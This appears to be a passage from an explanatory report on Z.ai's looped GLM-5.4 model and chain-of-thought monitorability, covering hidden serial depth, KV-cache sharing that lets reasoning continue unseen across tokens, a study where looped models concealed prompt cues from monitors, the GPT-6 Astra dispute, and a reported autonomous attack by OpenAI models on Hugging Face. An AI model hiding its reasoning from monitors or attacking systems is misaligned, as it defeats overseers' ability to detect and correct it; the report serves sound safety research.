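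Moonshot has since released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026) puts in the 3-trillion-parameter class. The article reports that early users found GLM-5.4 better overall than the Kimi model. This is the most direct comparison so far, but it doesn't settle the question because the article gives no scores and doesn't say what the users tried or how many there were.

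### GLM-5.5, Z.ai's own 3T model

Z.ai is also building a model that actually has about 3 trillion parameters. Its expected release date has moved several times. In October, 快科技 reported on notes circulating online from a call with a Zhipu expert. According to the notes, GLM-5.5 would have 2.5 to 3.5 trillion parameters, rather than the 1.6 trillion of earlier rumors, and would be released at the end of October or the start of November. The outlet cautioned that the information was unconfirmed.

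吕 reported that by 23 November the target was December. Three days later, Reuters reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and then hoped to finish training and launch it by the end of the year, as Faisal (2026) summarizes in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. One of Reuters's sources said that new US restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) also describes further delays as possible.

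The restrictions concern computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), the new rule requires suppliers to get an export license before sending US chips to a foreign data center that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries the computing power of more than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Faisal notes that Moonshot is particularly exposed because it trains its models on rented computing power and prefers overseas providers.

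The analysts' notes in 中财网 still gave December as the launch date on 29 November, but did not mention the reported problems. December is best understood as Z.ai's target, because the anonymous sources seem to have more specific information and the model had already missed at least one planned date.

Z.ai's plan for a larger model is consistent with the claim about GLM-5.4, because looping and adding parameters can both improve a model. 新智元 reports that Z.ai intends to increase both. But the investment suggests that the company expects more parameters to improve the model in ways that a second pass through 28 layers cannot.

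GLM-5.5 could test the parity claim much better than Kimi K3 does, because Z.ai would have trained both GLM-5.4 and GLM-5.5, presumably with similar data and methods. The comparison would be cleanest if GLM-5.5 had no loop. If it has one, Z.ai would also need to publish results for an unlooped version. Questions that the models have to answer from memory would be especially informative, because a model with four times the parameters should have its clearest lead on them.

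## What looping does to the readability of a model's reasoning

In Z.ai's 30B comparison, the looped version produced up to 15 percent less text than the unlooped one, mostly because its chains of thought were shorter. Z.ai says this is because some of the reasoning moved from the text into the loop. That would leave people less of the reasoning to read, and AI companies rely on chains of thought to find out what their models are doing.

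### Z.ai's inference and a rival explanation

Maier considers Z.ai's reading plausible but says the published table cannot separate it from other effects of the additional training. The conclusion needs four premises:

1. The looped model reaches answers at least as good with less text.
2. The missing text contained steps that the answer depended on.
3. The second pass now does those steps in the hidden state.
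4. The loop caused the change, and no other difference between the two versions did.

Z.ai's scores and output lengths support the first premise, at least on average. The second is doubtful, because chains of thought contain a lot of rechecking and abandoned attempts. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) mentions that more capable models may make fewer errors along the way and so need fewer tokens to recover from them. In that case the model no longer needs the missing text and isn't doing the equivalent work internally.

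The best evidence for the third premise comes from a different model, Inkling 2 Mini. It could do longer tasks without writing any reasoning when Thinking Machines Lab gave it more passes. Extra passes can therefore replace some written reasoning, though the result doesn't show that they did so in Z.ai's experiment.

The rival explanation concerns the fourth premise. If the looped version used part of its extra training computation on additional text, it may have learned from that text to write more concisely. A modest difference in training data could produce a reduction this small.

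### An experiment to separate the explanations

Z.ai could make three copies of its 30B base model. The first would train further with the loop, the second would train on the same text without it, and the third would skip this stage. All three would then get the same fine-tuning. The comparison should include only questions that all three answer correctly, since models often write more when they fail.

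The shorter text would be due to the loop if only the looped copy wrote less, and to the additional training if the second copy wrote just as little.

A further test could show whether the looped model still computes the steps it leaves out of its written reasoning. Take the problem (17 × 4 − 9) × 3, which has the intermediate results 68 and 59 and the answer 177. Researchers would look for cases where the model writes 177 without writing 59. They would then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a value from the hidden state, and apply it after each pass. If the probe detected 59 only after the second pass, that pass probably computed it.

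A network can hold a value without using it, so the researchers would also have to change the hidden state. They could replace the part that represents 59 with the part that represents 61, copied from another problem. If the model then answered 183, that would show it was using the hidden value. Running the same test on the unlooped copies would show how much they already use hidden values in a single pass.

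### What looped models compute in each pass

The published studies of looped models' hidden states do not examine GLM-5.4, but they show what researchers might find in it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tracked the hidden state from pass to pass. In many of the models, each layer in the loop approached its own fixed point, a state that further passes leave unchanged. Similarly, if you press a calculator's cosine key repeatedly in radians, the display settles at about 0.739 whatever number you start from. Because each layer had a different fixed point, the hidden state followed the same cycle on each pass.

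They also found that each pass tends to repeat the stages of processing an ordinary model goes through once. This looks more like repeated refinement than a chain of thought, where each line can take up a new step of the problem. Refinement could still shorten the written reasoning if it makes the model more certain and a more certain model checks its work less often. These findings may not apply to GLM-5.4, however, because it makes too few passes to settle into a cycle and its layers had learned their functions before Z.ai added the loop.

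*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examines whether every loop does the same thing. The weights are identical, but each pass starts from a different hidden state, so the same weights can perform different operations. Researchers have built looped transformers that execute multi-step programs with fixed weights, which shows that different passes can in principle perform different steps. The paper also cites a 2025 probing study by Lu and colleagues, which found that the states between passes do not always form a simple, readable chain of thought. If a probe failed to find 59 in Z.ai's model, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model hadn't computed it.

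Loops may have one advantage for this kind of research. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* who has worked with Huginn points out that a model with a variable number of passes must be able to turn the result of any pass into a token, so researchers can read the intermediate states the same way. But each reading gives only a possible next token, which the commenter considers much worse for monitoring than a coherent chain of thought.

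The method would work less well on GLM-5.4. Researchers with the weights could send the first pass's output straight to layer 55, but the model never learned to produce text from that state, and the gate lets through only part of the first pass's update.

### Why developers read chains of thought

A chain of thought can reveal a mistake or a bad intention before the model acts on it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one AI model review another's actions and reasoning text. Monitorability is how well such monitors can catch problems in a particular system. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that can read the chain of thought do better than those given only actions, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor. Shorter chains could therefore make a model harder to monitor, though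 the lost text might be mostly repetition.

Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. They asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Latent reasoning was one of the threats they had in mind, since a monitor that reads text can't detect reasoning steps in the model's hidden states.

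In July 2026, several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford, policy director at a Washington think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

### Why hard tasks have to pass through text

Korbak and colleagues' main reason for trusting chains of thought is an argument about architecture, which they make under the heading "Thinking Out Loud is Necessary for Hard Tasks". They start from the claim that the most severe harms require sophisticated planning. Such planning takes many serial steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before.

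In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers, and attention can carry it to later tokens only at the same layer or higher. To return a result from a late layer to an early one, the model has to write a token and read it back in. A long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through text.

Suppose a calculation has 500 serial steps and the model can do one step each time a layer runs. With 78 layer runs, it needs at least seven stretches of hidden computation, with six written results between them. With 106, it needs at least five stretches and four written results. Real models probably need several layers for many steps and write far more than the minimum, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect. Extra depth lets the model do more between written results, though it still needs text.

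The argument has gaps even for ordinary transformers. A harmful action that takes little planning may need no written reasoning. A model can also write down the steps it needs but leave out why it is taking them.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines a measure of roughly the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through readable text. Developers can calculate this depth from a model's design before training, without the tasks or prompts that most tests of monitorability need. Redwood Research recommends using it alongside tests of what a model can do without a chain of thought, because two models with the same depth can differ greatly in what they do with it.

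### How much hidden depth GLM-5.4 gains

GLM-5.4's loop raises the hidden depth from 78 to 106 layer runs. An ordinary model with 106 layers would have the same depth, and some have more, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024, which has 126. The practical gain may be smaller than 28 full layers because GLM-5.4's first pass writes only part of its update.

The limit of 106 holds only if the depth can't build up from one token to the next. Apart from the text, the KV cache is the only thing that GLM-5.4 carries between tokens, just as in an ordinary transformer. But *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that a shared cache can break the limit in a looped model. Its example is a memory-saving option in Huginn. Suppose the model makes ten passes but has room for only five sets of cache entries:

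1. The sixth pass overwrites the entries from the first.
2. When the next token makes its first pass, it reads what the previous token stored on its sixth.
3. It builds on that result for five more passes and stores its own sixth-pass entries for the token after it.

Each token can therefore add five passes to a chain that never appears as text. With Huginn's four core layers, five passes make 20 layer runs per token. The model would still write tokens, but they could be filler while the actual reasoning continued in the cache.

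GLM-5.4 also shares its cache between passes, but in the other direction. If the layer runs are numbered from 1 to 106, layer 30 is run 30 on the first pass and run 58 on the second. In run 58, a token reads entries that earlier tokens stored in run 30 and, for the most recent 128 tokens, in run 58. It never reads entries from a later run, and according to Maier, only the second pass uses the short window. A result from run 58 can therefore reach the next token only at run 58 or later, and the depth stays at 106 regardless of the text's length.

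The table applies the same count to other designs. The first row for Huginn assumes that every pass has its own cache.

| Design | Hidden layer runs in a row, one token | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 base model | 78 | 78 |
| GLM-5.4 | 106 | 106 |
| Huginn, 32 passes | 132 | 132 |
| Huginn, 10 passes sharing 5 sets of entries | 44 | About 20,000 |
| Recurrent Looped Transformer | 96 | About 48,000 |

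The last design, by Zhang, passes its final hidden state directly from each token to the next, so its depth grows with each token without any special use of the cache. By this measure, it differs from GLM-5.4 far more than GLM-5.4 differs from an ordinary transformer.

Z.ai's plan to vary the number of passes matters more for readability than the current release does. Ten passes, for example, would give 330 layer runs, more than four times the base model's depth. Changing the cache could have an even larger effect. If Z.ai let the first pass read the last pass's cache entries, as Fu's BeNice! method does, the hidden depth could grow with every token, even with only two passes.

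### A direct test of monitorability

Wang and colleagues tested whether looping makes chains of thought less informative. They used the two Ouro models because these can reason and run with different numbers of loops. They tried six and eight loops as well as the usual four.

In five of the eight tasks, the prompt included the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a condition the model should take into account. Another AI model, the monitor, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned this cue and relied on it.

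The model would have solved some questions without the cue, so the score corrects for that. If p₁ is the success rate with the cue and p₀ the rate without it, the share of successes due to the cue is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The monitorability score is the share of successful answers that the monitor flags, divided by R and capped at 1. For example, if the cue raises the success rate from 40 to 80 percent, R is 0.5. If the monitor flags 30 percent of the successful answers, the score is 0.6.

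The clearest declines came when the prompt told the model not to reveal the cue. These are the scores for the smaller model, in percent:

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Neither differences in success rate nor text length explained the declines. In some examples, the model with more loops used the guess only as an independent check or left it out.

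This is good evidence that extra passes can make concealment easier on some tasks, but weaker evidence that they make a model conceal things on its own, because the declines appeared when the prompt asked for concealment. The models also ran twice as many loops as usual, whereas GLM-5.4 was trained with the two passes it uses and has only 36 percent more depth than its base model.

Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones were systematically harder to monitor. The models differed in training data and style, which could hide a modest effect, but the result makes it unlikely that looping alone makes a chain of thought useless for monitoring.

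### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The question became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that recurrent depth would make less of Astra's "thinking" visible. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) describes the fear that competition might push companies towards "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in a form that people can't read, because plain English is an inefficient way for a model to reason. Hashim also reports that Ryan Greenblatt thought Astra's use of recurrent depth might be the worst setback for AI safety so far, if the story was accurate.

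*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes Greenblatt as accepting that Astra's recurrent depth seemed limited. His larger concern was that OpenAI could extend it until nearly all the reasoning was hidden. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. GLM-5.4 appeared less than three months later, although the available accounts do not show that Astra influenced Z.ai's decision.

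Others thought the reaction went too far. A commentator who writes as xuan compared recurrent depth to stacking more layers and promised to reconsider if Astra did the equivalent of about 100 full passes per token. Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true", welcomed the news but urged companies to go no further.

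Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether the looped architecture is related at all to the rumors that Astra was hiding its chain of thought, although the controversy often mixed the two together. With any architecture, a company can write software that hides a model's chain of thought from customers while its own safety staff still read it. It may have a commercial reason to do so, since competitors can train their own models on reasoning text they can copy. But the second pass of a loop leaves no reasoning text for the company to withhold or for its own staff to read.

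Kahn's article blurs this distinction by describing the final answer as the only natural-language output of a looped transformer. GLM-5.4 has a loop and still writes very long chains of thought.

Astra turned out to be harder to monitor than earlier OpenAI models, but the cause is disputed. Tomek Korbak, first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, who worked at OpenAI when Astra came out, attributed the difference to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitorability fell too far for greater capability alone to explain, and suggests training data, indirect pressure on the chain of thought and recurrent depth as other possible causes.

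A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), supports part of each view. It found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also improve this reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can also make models better at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. So architecture can affect monitorability, but monitorability would probably decline even without loops. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, found that the length of tasks models can do without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year.

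The LessWrong post about cache sharing adds a reason not to rely on depth alone. It reports a test in which OpenAI's models had to do long calculations without writing out any reasoning. Astra could handle calculations about four times as long as the next-best model could, and it still led by a factor of about three when the tasks were changed to rule out statistical shortcuts. Being at most twice as deep as GPT-4 would not obviously give Astra such a lead. The cause could be better use of the same depth, or a cache that lets hidden reasoning continue across tokens, and the test can't distinguish between them.

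A small increase in GLM-5.4's depth could therefore still cause a large change in what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Testers could measure this change by giving GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 the same calculations with written reasoning switched off, if the API allows it. The result would also reflect GLM-5.4's additional training, but it would show whether monitors can see less of the model's reasoning than before.

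Outsiders can at least calculate GLM-5.4's depth, because Z.ai has described its layers, passes and cache. OpenAI has not published these details for Astra. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice for AI models, developers report this to the AI Office. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to help create an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications. Such a standard would need more than a limit on the number of passes, since the Huginn example shows that the cache can matter more.
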